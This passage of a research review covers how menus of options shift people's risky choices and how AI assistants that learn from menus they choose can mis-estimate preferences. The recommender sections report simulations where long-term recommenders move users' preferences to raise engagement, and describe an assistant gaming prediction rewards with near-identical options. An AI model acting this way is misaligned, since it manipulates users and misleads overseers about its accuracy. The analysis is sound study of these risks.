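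Small changes of mind about a lottery's value can't explain this gap of 20 percentage points, because the two results should still have been in the opposite order. Random picking could explain it only if at least 40 percent of the picks were random, since completely random picks would produce a gap of 50 points (75 against 25 percent). That seems unlikely for people who had just given orderly valuations. The students still took some account of their earlier valuations. They picked the amount closest to their own valuation 40 percent of the time and the furthest one 21 percent of the time, which suggests a context weight well below 1.

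### Little carry-over from earlier menus

Stewart and colleagues found little sign that people judge a lottery against the ones they saw shortly before, though they may judge it against others on the same page. They asked 14 people to value 100 lotteries in random order. The expected value of the previous lottery helped to predict the next answer for only one person, about as many as expected by chance.

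In another experiment, 35 people each made 36 choices between a lottery and a sure amount. Half of the choices were the same for everyone. In the other half, some people were offered low sure amounts, which made the lottery look attractive, and the rest were offered high ones, which made it look unattractive. On the shared choices, the people offered low amounts took the lottery 47 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for those offered high amounts. The difference was in the expected direction but not significant, and the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more. When Stewart and colleagues pooled other experiments from their laboratory, they found a significant effect of only two or three points.

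So a badly chosen menu probably won't distort the user's next choice much by itself, but an assistant can carry the distortion forward if it uses her pick to build the next menu.

### Retirement investments

Context effects also appear in decisions closer to those an assistant would handle. Vlaev, Chater and Stewart (2006), in *Financial Prospect Relativity*, asked 36 Oxford students to imagine earning £25,000 a year and choose how much of their retirement savings to put into risky assets. Most of the questions came with a table showing how each choice would affect their pension. One group could choose any share from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten, another from 0 to 50 percent, and a third from 50 to 100 percent.

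In the full-range group, 20 percent of choices were at or above 50 percent, and only 7 percent were above it. In the 50-to-100 group, 53 percent of choices were above 50 percent, even though students could have chosen 50 percent itself. In the 0-to-50 group, only 3 percent of choices were at the upper limit. The students in the 50-to-100 group still favoured the safe end of their range, so unlike the Warwick students, they showed some attachment to an absolute level of risk.

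The spacing of the options mattered as well as the range. In another experiment with 24 students, one menu offered 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 100 percent, and the other offered 0, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100. On the first menu, 13 percent of choices were for 50 percent and none were for 100. If preferences were fixed, at most 13 percent of choices on the second menu should have been above 50 percent, but about a third were.

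The 2007 study used similar ranges with working people and pension figures checked by actuaries. Vlaev and colleagues sent questionnaires to 600 people and got 64 back. To make the decisions more realistic, they first asked about each person's income, spending and savings. In the group offered shares from 50 to 100 percent, 41 percent of choices were above 50 percent. People who want that much risk should choose 50 percent when offered only 0 to 50 percent, but just 11 percent of choices in that group were for 50 percent.

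The participants also rated how much risk they were prepared to take, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was about the same in all three groups. Within each group, people with higher ratings chose riskier investments, with correlations of 0.50 to 0.68. The menu seems to have changed how much risk people took without removing the differences between bold and cautious people. Four other measures, including a well-known set of questions about gambling with lifetime income, didn't predict choices consistently, but groups of about 20 are too small to show much about which questions work best.

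*How Much Is Investor Autonomy Worth?* (Benartzi and Thaler, 2002) found a compromise effect in similar decisions. The survey offered retirement income plans such as a sure $900 a month or an even chance of $1,100 or $800. Vlaev and colleagues report that people who saw plans A, B and C, in order of risk, often preferred B to C, while people who saw B, C and D often preferred C to B. Someone with fixed preferences would rank B and C the same way whether the third plan was A or D. Benartzi and Thaler also showed investors the likely outcomes of their own portfolio and of the median portfolio among their peers, and a majority preferred the median one.

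Earlier work by the same two economists, also described by Vlaev and colleagues, suggests that the mix of funds on offer also affects how much people invest in stocks. Some savers divide their money evenly among the available funds. With one stock fund and one bond fund, they put half of their money into stocks. If the employer adds another stock fund, the share rises to two thirds. In a sample of US pension plans, those with a higher proportion of stock funds had more of their assets in stocks. These savers were investing real money, but the finding is weaker evidence of cause and effect because employers may offer more stock funds where employees want them.

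It isn't clear how much people lose through such choices. Vlaev and colleagues acknowledge that someone who is nearly indifferent between two options loses little if the menu changes which one she picks. But they also cite Michael Brennan and Walter Torous, who calculated that an investor with an α of −1 would lose 25 percent of her welfare over 20 years with a portfolio that didn't match her preferences.

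They see the effect as an opportunity for financial advisers, who could offer a cautious client a safer range of options or encourage people to take more risk by showing them a riskier range. An assistant that did this couldn't treat the client's choice as independent evidence of what she wanted.

### Measuring the pull towards the middle

The largest of these experiments, by a different group of researchers, is *Measuring and Controlling for the Compromise Effect When Estimating Risk Preference Parameters* (Beauchamp, Benjamin and colleagues, 2018), which gave 550 people recruited online 64 price lists each, with seven rows per list. One list compared a lottery, a 10 percent chance of $100 and otherwise $50, with sure amounts from $57.00 down to $53.60. Five randomly assigned groups saw the same highest and lowest amounts but different spacing in between. With even spacing, the middle amount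 was about $55.30, slightly more than the lottery's expected value of $55. In other groups the amounts were bunched towards one end, which raised or lowered the middle amount. Someone who always switched from the sure amount to the lottery in the middle of the list would look risk seeking on some lists and risk averse on others.

When Beauchamp and colleagues fitted a standard prospect-theory model, the loss aversion coefficient ranged from 1.75 under one spacing to 1.06 under another. The second figure is not significantly different from 1, so an analyst with only that group's data could have concluded that people weren't loss averse. Probability weighting and the curvature of utility also changed with the spacing.

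They then added a term for the position of each row. In the new model, a person takes the sure amount in row i instead of the lottery if

[U(sure amount) − U(lottery)] / σ + c_i > ε

Here σ sets how much the difference in utility matters compared with position and chance, and ε is a random disturbance. The position term c_i is positive in the top rows, where the sure amounts are largest, and negative in the bottom rows. This makes people more likely to take the sure amount near the top and the lottery near the bottom, so they tend to switch near the middle. The seven position terms must sum to zero, so they can't create a general preference for safety or risk.

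In the first and last rows, position affected choices as much as a 17 to 23 percent change in the lottery's value would, or $9 to $13 for a lottery worth about $55. The sure amounts on the example list differ by only $3.40, so a row's position on such a list could easily affect choices more than the sure amount it offers.

Including the position terms removed most of the bias. The curvature estimates no longer depended on the spacing. Loss aversion was about 1.31 overall and varied much less between groups, although a slight trend remained (significant only at the 10 percent level).

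Beauchamp and colleagues point out that the figure of 17 to 23 percent may not apply elsewhere. Their software filled in the remaining rows once a person had marked where she switched, which may have encouraged people to think about the middle. Only the lists with gains carried real payments, with a one-in-six chance that one choice would count. The pull toward the middle was stronger on the unpaid lists with losses, perhaps because people were tired or less motivated, but it was still clearly present on the paid lists.

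### Telling a middle option from a preferred one

An assistant can add a similar term to the logit model. On the menu with A (a 0.1 chance of $100), B (an even chance of $10 or $1) and C (a sure $4), suppose being in the middle adds $1 to B's value. This is about a fifth of what B is worth to a user with an α of 0.6, roughly the size of the effect Beauchamp and colleagues measured. With a sensitivity of 1 and equal priors over α values of 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, three picks of B in a row would raise the probability that α is 0.6 from one third to 0.61, compared with 0.70 without the extra term.

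The assistant can't learn how large the extra value is for a particular user by repeating the same menu. Beauchamp and colleagues note that researchers can separate the effects of position and preference even without five randomised groups, as long as the middle row represents a different level of risk aversion on different lists. The assistant could follow up with a menu of B, A and D, where D is a 0.05 chance of $200 and B is now the safest option. A user with an α of 0.6 still values B at $4.58, compared with $2.15 for A and $1.36 for D, and would usually choose it again, whereas a user who always takes the middle option would switch to A.

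### A disputed result about loss aversion

In 2015, Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart reported that loss aversion disappeared, and even reversed, when they changed the ranges of gains and losses in a series of even-odds gambles. Quentin André and Bart de Langhe objected in 2021 that each group's estimate came from a different set of gambles. When they analysed only the gambles that all the groups had seen, the pattern disappeared. Walasek, Stewart and Timothy Mullett replied that the ranges did affect which gambles people accepted, but agreed that the estimated coefficient was not a reliable measure of loss aversion.

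The objection applies to any study that fits a formula to different menus and compares the results. If the formula is slightly wrong, its parameters can change with the menu even when people's preferences don't. This could account for some of the variation that Beauchamp and colleagues found before their correction, since the five groups saw different sure amounts. It could also affect the values of α calculated above from the Warwick lotteries. The direct comparisons of choices in the Warwick and retirement experiments are less vulnerable, because they don't depend on a particular utility formula, only on the assumption that people whose favourite is missing take the nearest option.

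### Decoys, defaults and stated averages

Researchers have tested other features of a menu, such as decoys, less thoroughly with risky options. A decoy is clearly worse than one of the other options but not clearly worse than the rest. In consumer studies, adding one makes the option that beats it more popular. Stewart and colleagues mention an unpublished study by John Payne, James Bettman and Itamar Simonson in which people chose between two lotteries with three possible outcomes each. Adding a decoy significantly increased the share who chose the lottery that was better than the decoy in every respect. An assistant could create a decoy by accident by listing two similar flights, one both slower and less reliable than the other.

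Defaults can also affect how much risk people take. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea reported in 2001 that many employees automatically enrolled in a company pension plan stayed in its default investment, a low-risk money market fund, although few earlier employees had chosen that arrangement for themselves. An assistant that preselects an itinerary should therefore not treat a user's acceptance like an active choice.

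Beauchamp and colleagues suggest that shuffling the rows of a price list might weaken the pull towards the middle but would also make the list harder to read. They did test whether stating a lottery's expected value helps. Showing half of their participants a sentence such as "On average, you would gain $55 from taking this gamble" had no detectable effect on curvature or loss aversion. An earlier experiment by Glenn Harrison and Elisabet Rutström did find an effect. Beauchamp and colleagues suggest that this may be because its lotteries had four outcomes and were harder to average mentally.

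### Why does the menu matter?

One explanation is that people have no stored level of acceptable risk and work out a preference from whatever is in front of them. Stewart and colleagues, who favour this view, apply range–frequency theory, which Allen Parducci developed to describe how people judge quantities such as size. According to the theory, how large something seems depends on its position between the lowest and highest values on display and on its rank among them:

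S = r × (i − 1) / (n − 1) + (1 − r) × (x_i − x_1) / (x_n − x_1)

where x_i is the i-th lowest of n values and r is the weight on rank. Suppose r is 0.5 and an investor likes options that seem about halfway up the scale, with an S of 0.5. On the retirement menu of 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 100 percent, the closest option is 40 percent, with an S of 0.53. On the menu of 0, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 percent, it is 60 percent, with an S of 0.47. This investor has a stable taste, but it is for a relative position and not for an amount of risk.

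The theory fits the finding that bolder people choose riskier options within each range. Its simple form doesn't explain why people offered 50 to 100 percent in risky assets tended to choose options near 50. Vlaev and colleagues suggest that people may also consider things other than the options shown, such as their income and current savings.

Beauchamp and colleagues instead model people as having stable preferences and a separate bias towards the middle. The best evidence for this is that their estimates became nearly the same across the five groups once they allowed for the bias. But all five groups saw lists with the same end points, so we can learn little from their experiment about what happens when the whole range moves, which is where Stewart and colleagues found the largest effects.

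It may also be reasonable to learn from the menu. Someone who doesn't know how much risk is sensible might assume that whoever wrote the list included options to suit different people. If she thinks she is a little bolder than average, she would pick something slightly riskier than the middle option. Emir Kamenica's *Contextual Inference in Markets* (2008) develops this idea for shoppers who are unsure what suits them and draw conclusions from the range of products a firm sells.

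People's answers about how much television they watch depend on the range of the answer scale. Norbert Schwarz, whom Stewart and colleagues cite, found that this effect disappeared when researchers gave people reason not to treat the scale as informative, for example by saying that they were only testing whether it was suitable. In their cake-cutting experiment, Stewart and colleagues tried to limit similar inferences by having one person hand out the options and another make the final choice. The options offered still affected what people chose, though participants could still have wondered why they had been given those particular options.

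As a better test, they propose generating the options visibly at random, for example with a roulette wheel. The effect should disappear if people are drawing sensible conclusions from the menu, but remain if it is a bias like anchoring, in which even random numbers influence people's estimates.

An assistant's users have more reason than laboratory participants to draw conclusions from the options they see, because the assistant selects those options for them. A traveller who sees only layovers of three hours or more may suspect that travellers often miss shorter connections at that airport. Her choice of a four-hour layover would then partly reflect her trust in the assistant's selection, and she might choose differently if it explained that it had left out shorter connections because it had classed her as cautious. The explanation would help less if she simply liked the middle option, but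 the assistant could correct for that by varying the menus. If her only preference is for something about halfway up the list, the assistant will have to decide on some other basis how much risk the list should cover.

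## What goes wrong when an assistant learns from menus it chose itself?

An assistant that builds each menu around its current estimate of the user can go wrong in three ways. In the earlier example, a traveller was offered layovers of three, four or five hours. The menu left out a 90-minute connection she might have preferred, and the four-hour layover's place in the middle may have swayed her choice. She may also come to dislike tight connections after a year of long, uneventful layovers, in which case the assistant will have changed the preference it was trying to measure.

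Adding a 90-minute connection to the next menu would reveal a missed preference for one, but it wouldn't undo a year of habit.

### A simple model of the loop

The following model is an illustration with made-up numbers. Risk runs from 0 (safest) to 100 (riskiest). The user's ideal level is θ, and the assistant centres each menu on its estimate, m. As in the previous section, a user with a context weight of w chooses

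c = (1 − w)θ + wm

The assistant then moves its estimate a fraction η of the way towards her choice:

new m = m + η(c − m) = m + η(1 − w)(θ − m)

Each round therefore multiplies the error, θ − m, by 1 − η(1 − w). Suppose the user's ideal is 50, the assistant's first guess is 20, and η is 0.5:

| w | First choice | Estimate after ten rounds | Share of the error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50.0 | 0.1% |
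| 0.5 | 35 | 48.3 | 6% |
| 0.8 | 26 | 39.5 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 21.5 | 26.7 | 78% |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 100% |

At w = 1, the user picks the middle of every menu, so the assistant's first guess never changes. Machine-learning researchers call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. An estimate is stable if the data it generates would not change it. When w is below 1, the only stable estimate is the user's true ideal, but at w = 1 every estimate is stable, including wrong ones.

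Most statistical learners would correct their errors more slowly than the model so far suggests, because they adjust their estimates less and less as data accumulate. Suppose the assistant starts with a standard deviation of 20 around its guess and treats every pick as an independent measurement of θ, with a random error of 10 points. If w is 0.8, then after ten picks its standard deviation is 3.1 and its estimate is still about 17 points too low on average. After 100 picks the standard deviation is 1.0 and the estimate is 11 points too low. At w = 1 the standard deviation shrinks just as quickly, but the error stays at 30 points.

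Checking predictions against the user's choices on these menus won't reveal the problem. The average gap between the estimate and her choice is (1 − w)(θ − m), so at w = 0.8 an estimate that is 30 points off seems to be off by 6. At w = 1 the predictions are right on average, even though the assistant has learned nothing about her.

### Separating the user from the menu

If the assistant always centres its menus on 30 and the user's average choice is 38, it can't tell what she wants. Her ideal could be 38 with no context effect, 46 with a context weight of 0.5, or 70 with a weight of 0.8. Repeating the same menu would measure the 38 more precisely but wouldn't rule out any of these.

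A second menu position would. Suppose her average choice is 38 when the centre is 30, and 62 when the centre is 70. Then

w = (62 − 38) / (70 − 30) = 0.6

and 38 = 0.4θ + 0.6 × 30, so θ is 50. Both menus need an option near 50, which they would have if one ran from 0 to 60 and the other from 40 to 100. Otherwise a missing favourite could look like a context effect.

The loop moves the centre by itself, and if users made no random errors, this would be enough to estimate w. In the example with w = 0.8, the centre moves from 20 to 23 after the first pick and the choice moves from 26 to 28.4, so dividing 2.4 by 3 recovers 0.8. But with a random error of 10 points in each pick, an estimate of w from these two choices would have a standard deviation of nearly 5, which is too large to be useful for a number between 0 and 1. Ten picks with the centre at 30 and ten with it at 70 would reduce the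 standard deviation to 0.11.

Even with well-placed menus, an assistant needs more picks to learn θ when the context effect is strong, because each choice depends less on θ. If the centres lie at equal distances on either side of the user's ideal, the number of picks needed for a given precision grows in proportion to 1 / (1 − w)². Compared with no context effect, that is about 6 times as many picks at w = 0.6 and 25 times as many at w = 0.8. The calculation also assumes that w is the same on every menu. An assistant could check this by adding a third centre. If w is constant, the average choices should lie on a straight line when plotted against the centres.

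### Options the user never saw

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. A robot that sees her purchase but wrongly assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger pack will conclude that she likes flashy packaging and high prices.

The same mistake can badly distort an estimate of risk preference. Take the three lotteries from earlier sections: A (a 0.1 chance of $100), B ($10 or $1 at even odds) and C (a sure $4). An assistant shows a user only B and C, and she picks B. Suppose it has stored the pick but not the menu, and later treats it as a choice from all three. With a sensitivity of 1 and three equally likely types, it gets the wrong answer by a wide margin:

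| Risk exponent α | If it assumes she saw A, B and C | If it knows she saw B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 (risk neutral) | 0.01 | 0.43 |

The most likely type has become almost impossible, because the assistant believes that she turned down a lottery she never saw.

Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors on four grids where a robot had to learn from a person's demonstrations how much to avoid lava. They measured regret, the loss in performance compared with a robot that knew which demonstrations the person could have chosen. The median regret was zero for every kind of error, so a wrong assumption often did no harm, but the average was much higher in some cases. When the best demonstration was one that only the robot thought possible, the average regret was 0.23 if the robot's assumed set included everything the person had considered. If the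 set left out some of those options, the average was 2.06 and the worst case was 24.7.

The large losses came from cases where the robot learned the opposite of the truth. A travel assistant could make the same mistake. Suppose a user who likes short layovers is offered only four hours or five, because the flights with shorter layovers have sold out, and she picks four. If the assistant's records list the alternatives as 90 minutes, two hours and three hours, she appears to have chosen the longest layover.

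Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options when the true set is uncertain, since this makes the worst errors less likely. An assistant doesn't need to make this assumption about its own menus, because it can record what it displayed. But it still won't know which options the user noticed. In a study of film recommendations in the *DecisionsRecSys11 Proceedings*, 24 people made 7 percent of their clicks on the second page when the films were in a list, compared with 25 percent when they were in a grid. Not choosing a flight at the bottom of a long list is therefore weak evidence that the user rejected it.

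### When the assistant shows its estimate

An assistant can also influence users by telling them what it expects them to like. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested this in three laboratory experiments, two with television programmes and one with jokes (*Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, 2013). A 2011 workshop version gives the design and results of the television studies.

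In the first study, 206 people watched the same sitcom episode and rated it from 1 to 5. Before watching, some saw a made-up prediction of their own rating, either 1.5 or 4.5. Their ratings averaged 3.48 after the high prediction and 2.78 after the low one. The effect was about as large when the prediction appeared after the episode, which suggests that it changed how people formed their ratings rather than how they experienced the episode. When the experimenters described the recommender as an early version with tentative predictions, the averages were 3.08 and 2.83, and the difference was no longer significant.

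The second experiment used real predictions from a recommender, with 197 people who each watched a programme they hadn't seen before. The experimenters raised some predictions by 1.5 points, lowered others by 1.5 and left the rest unchanged. Relative to the true prediction, people's ratings were 0.40 higher in the raised group and 0.12 lower in the lowered group. People who saw an accurate prediction gave almost the same ratings as people who saw none (0.13 and 0.14 above the prediction). In the third experiment, the adjustments varied for each person, and the effect was linear.

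These results imply a fairly small context weight. A difference of 3 points in the displayed prediction changed ratings by 0.70 in the first experiment and 0.52 in the second, which would make w about 0.23 and 0.17. In the model above, with w = 0.2 and η = 0.5, less than 1 percent of the error is left after ten rounds. But the weight may be larger for choices about risk. Deciding how much risk to take is harder than rating a programme one has just watched, and the choices among lotteries in the previous section implied weights of up to 1. The effect of describing the recommender as tentative also suggests that an assistant will influence users more if they trust it.

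The workshop paper lists three dangers of such biased ratings: they contaminate the recommender's data, make the recommender look more accurate than it is, and let outsiders manipulate it. For example, a hotel that could raise its predicted score would also raise the scores guests gave it afterwards.

### How one user's menu affects another's

The damage can spread between users when an assistant learns from many of them at once. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated communities of 100 users with fixed preferences. The users favoured items near the top of their recommendations, and the recommenders learned from what the users consumed.

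When a simulated recommender trained only once, users' behaviour became slightly too similar, then returned to the level of similarity that would have served them best. When it retrained every round on data shaped by its own recommendations, users kept becoming more alike without a matching gain in enjoyment. This happened with four recommendation methods but not with random recommendations. Users who became most similar to their nearest neighbours tended to benefit least from the system. Users' preferences never changed in the simulation, so all the harm came from which items they saw and in what order.

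Something similar could happen with the hierarchical models that estimate a population's risk preferences together with each individual's. Suppose α varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.2, and every new user sees a menu centred on the population average. If w is 0.6, users' choices will differ only 40 percent as much as their ideals do, so the assistant will estimate the spread at 0.08. It will then treat unusual choices as noise. In the earlier example, the model gave a user's own data a weight of 50 percent after four choices. With the narrower spread, that weight would be 14 percent, so a cautious user would keep getting menus meant for an average one.

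### When the preference itself changes

The model has so far kept the user's ideal, θ, fixed. Suppose instead that it moves a tenth of the way towards the centre of the menu in each round. With w = 0.8 and η = 0.5, the assistant's estimate also moves a tenth of the way towards her ideal in each round. If they start at 50 and 20, they converge on 35. After ten rounds only 11 percent of the gap is left, compared with 35 percent when her ideal was fixed. Half of the reduction comes from the change in her ideal, even though it looks as if the assistant is learning faster.

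It is less clear whether recommendations change people's tastes in this way. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) mentions an analysis of film ratings in which people watched a narrower range of films over time, but also studies of online news that found no such effect. For risk, earlier choices had little influence on later ones in the lottery experiments in the previous section. Those experiments lasted one session, so they can't rule out a change over months of bookings.

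Jiang and colleagues show what could happen if exposure did reinforce interest. In their simulation, a recommender offered five items at a time. A click shifted the user's interest in an item slightly, and a missed click shifted it by the same amount in the other direction. Four of the five recommenders quickly narrowed their suggestions to the five items whose appeal grew fastest. Recommenders given the user's interests from the start drove those interests to extremes faster than recommenders that had to learn them, so more accurate estimates would not have prevented the problem. Random recommendations also drove interests to extremes eventually, but much more slowly.

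Jiang and colleagues propose one remedy, which is to keep adding new items and limit how often the user sees each one. This works better for films and news than for risk. An assistant can always find new flights, but the user will keep seeing a similar range of risk.

The recommenders in that simulation had no incentive to change users' interests, but a system that learns to maximise a long-term reward may have one. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users who chose less randomly when they held certain preferences, which made them easier to satisfy. One recommender maximised engagement at each step, and another used reinforcement learning to maximise it over a longer period. A third also used reinforcement learning, but its reward depended partly on how well its suggestions suited the preferences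 users had at the start and those they would have developed under random recommendations.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by original preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with the added terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by moving users towards a single set of preferences. Judged by the users' original preferences, the outcome had slightly negative value. The added terms prevented most of this but reduced engagement by 30 percent, or by 14 percent when the recommenders trained on a learned model of the users instead of the users themselves. Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a setting that rewarded changing people's preferences, so the experiment shows that this incentive can lead recommenders to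 do so, but not how often it does.

An assistant rewarded each time a user accepts its suggestion could have a similar incentive. If travellers with moderate tastes were the easiest to predict, the assistant would gain from making everyone's tastes moderate.

### Is there an objective without this incentive?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, looked for a goal that would avoid the problem. Their main example is a man who dislikes conspiracy theories but would enjoy them if he came to believe them. Showing them to him costs 100 points the first time, by his current preferences, and earns 100 points each time after that. A system that maximises his satisfaction at each moment will therefore choose to convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. They compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each:

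| Whose preferences count? | Problem |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | Rewards moving her to preferences that are easier to satisfy |
| The user's at the end | Ignores what she wanted earlier, which leaves even more room for influence |
| The user's at the start | Can lock her into old preferences, or push her away from them |
| Those she would have had without the system | Can't help her improve on them, and may still reward influence |
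| The user's at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often leaves the system unable to do anything |
| The user's at the next step only | Makes the system less capable and can still reward clickbait |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Requires the designer to choose, and may still move her away from it |
| All the preferences she could have, none of which may be worse off than without the system | May also allow only inaction |

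Regular retraining may not remove the lock-in. Suppose an assistant measures a traveller's risk preference when she signs up, then offers her only safe itineraries. If she gets used to them, she will ask for safe itineraries when the assistant measures her preference again, and the new data will seem to confirm the old estimate.

A system that plans fewer steps ahead has less opportunity to influence people, but it can also miss the long-term harms of influence. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks now but loses the user's trust later, so only a system that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no planning horizon removes every incentive to influence the user.

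### Assistants built in 2026

Recent assistants learn from how users respond to their suggestions. *Promptile* (2026) describes a system that suggests fragments of past prompts for reuse. The system records whether the user accepts, rejects, replaces or revises each fragment, and gives lower priority to those that users often reject in similar situations. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) trains an assistant on conversations with simulated users before it adapts to a real one. This gives the assistant a first guess for a new user, which matters for a long time when context effects are strong.

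Two other papers warn about this circularity. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) argues that a chatbot and its user adapt to each other, so that by their 500th interaction neither is the same as at the tenth. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) notes that repeated choices may reflect an existing preference, the influence of earlier exposure, or both. It recommends that evaluations of AI assistants examine how the interaction shapes a user's later requests. Both papers are conceptual and don't measure how large the effect is.

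No experiment seems to have tested the full loop for risk preferences, with real users, menus that adapt to their choices, and an independent measure of how much risk they wanted. Existing studies cover parts of it. They show that people choose differently from different menus, that displayed predictions change ratings, and that simulated recommenders can get stuck learning from data their own recommendations produced. How quickly a travel or investment assistant would go wrong, or correct itself, depends mainly on w, which nobody has measured for such an assistant.

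### Recording and varying the menus

The easiest remedy is to store every menu with the user's choice, including the order of the options and any default. Clatterbuck and colleagues say that data about behaviour should include the options a person decided against, and Chaney and colleagues advise designers to log what the recommender was doing when users made their choices. These records take up some storage and raise privacy concerns, since they reveal more about the user than her bookings alone. They prevent the false rejection of lottery A in the earlier example but provide no new information about options that the assistant never shows.

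If the assistant chooses menus partly at random and records the probabilities, it can also reweight its data. A pick of an option that had a 5 percent chance of appearing would count 20 times as much as a pick of one that always appears. In a preliminary test with repeated training, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting could make users both less alike and better off. But weighting gives a few rare picks a large influence on the estimate, and it can't make up for options that had no chance of appearing.

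Varying the menus lets the assistant measure w, but it sometimes means showing the user options that suit her less well. For a user with an ideal of 50 and a w of 0.6, menus centred on 30 and 70 pull her choices 12 points away from her ideal, while menus centred on 45 and 55 pull them only 3 points. The closer pair needs 16 times as many picks to measure w equally well. If the harm grows with the square of the distance, both designs do the same total harm, since 12² is 16 times 3², but the wider pair finishes sooner.

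Not testing can also leave the user worse off. If the assistant's estimate stays near 20, this user will choose around 32 on every menu, which is 18 points from her ideal and worse than either test menu. The assistant therefore has a strong reason to vary the menus for a new user, and a weaker one once her choices on differently placed menus agree.

The assistant should vary its menus only among options that a doctor would consider acceptable, because a patient shouldn't see an unsuitable treatment for the sake of better data. It should also move the centre of the menu rather than rely on a single very wide one. A wide menu is less likely to leave out the user's favourite, but she may still be drawn to the middle.

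*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field experiment, offers some support for bringing in fresh data. The intervention gave a recommender new and informative data, which allowed it to correct mistaken estimates of what users liked.

### Answers from outside the menu

A "none of these" button lets a user reject the whole range. If the traveller presses it when she sees layovers of three to five hours, the assistant learns that it may have misjudged her, but not why, because she may dislike the prices or the airline. With two buttons, for shorter and longer layovers, it would also learn which she wants. *Promptile* gets even more information when a user rewrites a suggestion, since the revision shows what she wanted instead.

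The button works best for users with a firm ideal, who need it least, because they notice when that ideal is missing from the menu. A user who is happy with the middle of any menu has no reason to object. Pressing the button also means more searching, so a busy user may settle for a four-hour layover. The assistant should therefore not treat an unpressed button as approval.

The assistant could also ask about risk without showing any options. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest questions such as how early a traveller usually gets to the airport and how often she misses flights. They also cite a survey of about 22,000 Germans by Thomas Dohmen and others, in which people's stated willingness to take risks in general predicted their behaviour in experiments with real payoffs. People's answers may be wrong because they misremember or want to make a good impression, but not because of which options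 the assistant last showed them.

Such an answer is useful only if the assistant gives it enough weight. Suppose the answer has a random error of 15 points. Before the first menu, when the standard deviation of the assistant's estimate is 20, the answer gets a weight of 64 percent. After 100 picks from the assistant's own menus, the standard deviation has fallen to 1.0, and the same answer gets less than half a percent. The assistant should therefore ask early, or allow for the influence of its menus before it combines the answer with the estimate from the picks.

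The wording of a follow-up question also matters. In an example from Clatterbuck and colleagues, the assistant reminds the user of her preference for lower risk, then asks whether she would like a longer layover. The reminder brings the assistant's estimate of her preference back into the question, which the television experiments suggest could affect her answer. A neutral question would leave the reminder out.

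### Correcting for the menu in the model

Once the assistant has an estimate of w, it can remove the pull of the menu from each choice:

estimate of θ = (c − wm) / (1 − w)

For the user who chose 32 from a menu centred on 20, a w of 0.6 gives the correct ideal of 50. The result is sensitive to errors in w:

| Assumed w | Estimated ideal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 44 |
| 0.6 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 60 |
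| 0.8 | 80 |

A rough correction is better than none, as long as it isn't too strong. If the assistant assumed a w of 0.8, it would go from treating a moderate user as cautious to treating her as reckless. Dividing by 1 − w also magnifies random errors in her choices, by a factor of 2.5 at w = 0.6. An assistant that has seen only a few of a user's choices could start with a w estimated across many users whose menus it varied at random, then adjust it as it learns more about her.

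The correction also can't detect a change in the user's ideal. To detect one, the assistant would have to repeat the pair of test menus months later. Even then, a difference might come from a change in the user's circumstances rather than from the assistant. Carroll and colleagues' 2022 simulation uses random recommendations to approximate how preferences would develop without a recommender. Doing the same with real travellers would mean giving some of them worse suggestions for months.

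### Limits on rewarding predictability

Designers can undo all these remedies if they reward the assistant for correct predictions or accepted suggestions on menus it chose itself. The easiest way to predict a user's choice is to offer her three nearly identical flights. If she tends to pick the middle option, the predictions will look even better, and an assistant that learned to exploit this would have no incentive to learn what she wanted.

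Chaney and colleagues point out that tests on past data favour recommenders similar to the one running when users made their choices. A new assistant that correctly identified bold travellers could therefore score badly on records from an older assistant that had shown them only safe flights.

A fairer test counts only predictions for menus that the assistant didn't design, such as those with randomly placed centres. This leaves less data for testing, because most menus will still follow the assistant's estimate. The test also misses changes that the assistant causes in users' preferences, because an assistant that has made users more cautious may predict their caution correctly on any menu. The added terms in the 2022 simulation address this, but they treat any departure from a few approved patterns as suspect. If the assistant showed a traveller that tight connections usually work and she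 became bolder as a result, the change would count against the assistant, even if she was glad to have learned this.

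## Does a risk preference measured in one set of choices hold in others?

An assistant that has learned how a traveller feels about tight connections may have to rebook her flights a year later, or help her choose investments. Psychologists use three standards to judge whether a measure is suitable for such uses. Reliability is how consistently it ranks the same people when they take it again. Convergent validity is how well it agrees with other measures of the same thing. Predictive validity is how well it predicts what people do outside the test. Researchers usually express all three as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Zhu, Shou and Smithson (2025), in *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, state the conventional thresholds. A measure should correlate at least 0.8 with itself after a week or two, and at least 0.5 with others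 intended to measure the same thing.

A measure can be reliable without being valid, as with the user who consistently takes the middle option whatever the menu.

### Stability over time

The largest review of these measures, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), covers 358 measures and 579,114 respondents in 57 samples. In propensity measures, people report how willing they are to take risks. In frequency measures, they report how often they do risky things, such as drinking or smoking. In behavioural measures, they choose between lotteries or play a game in which they can win or lose money.

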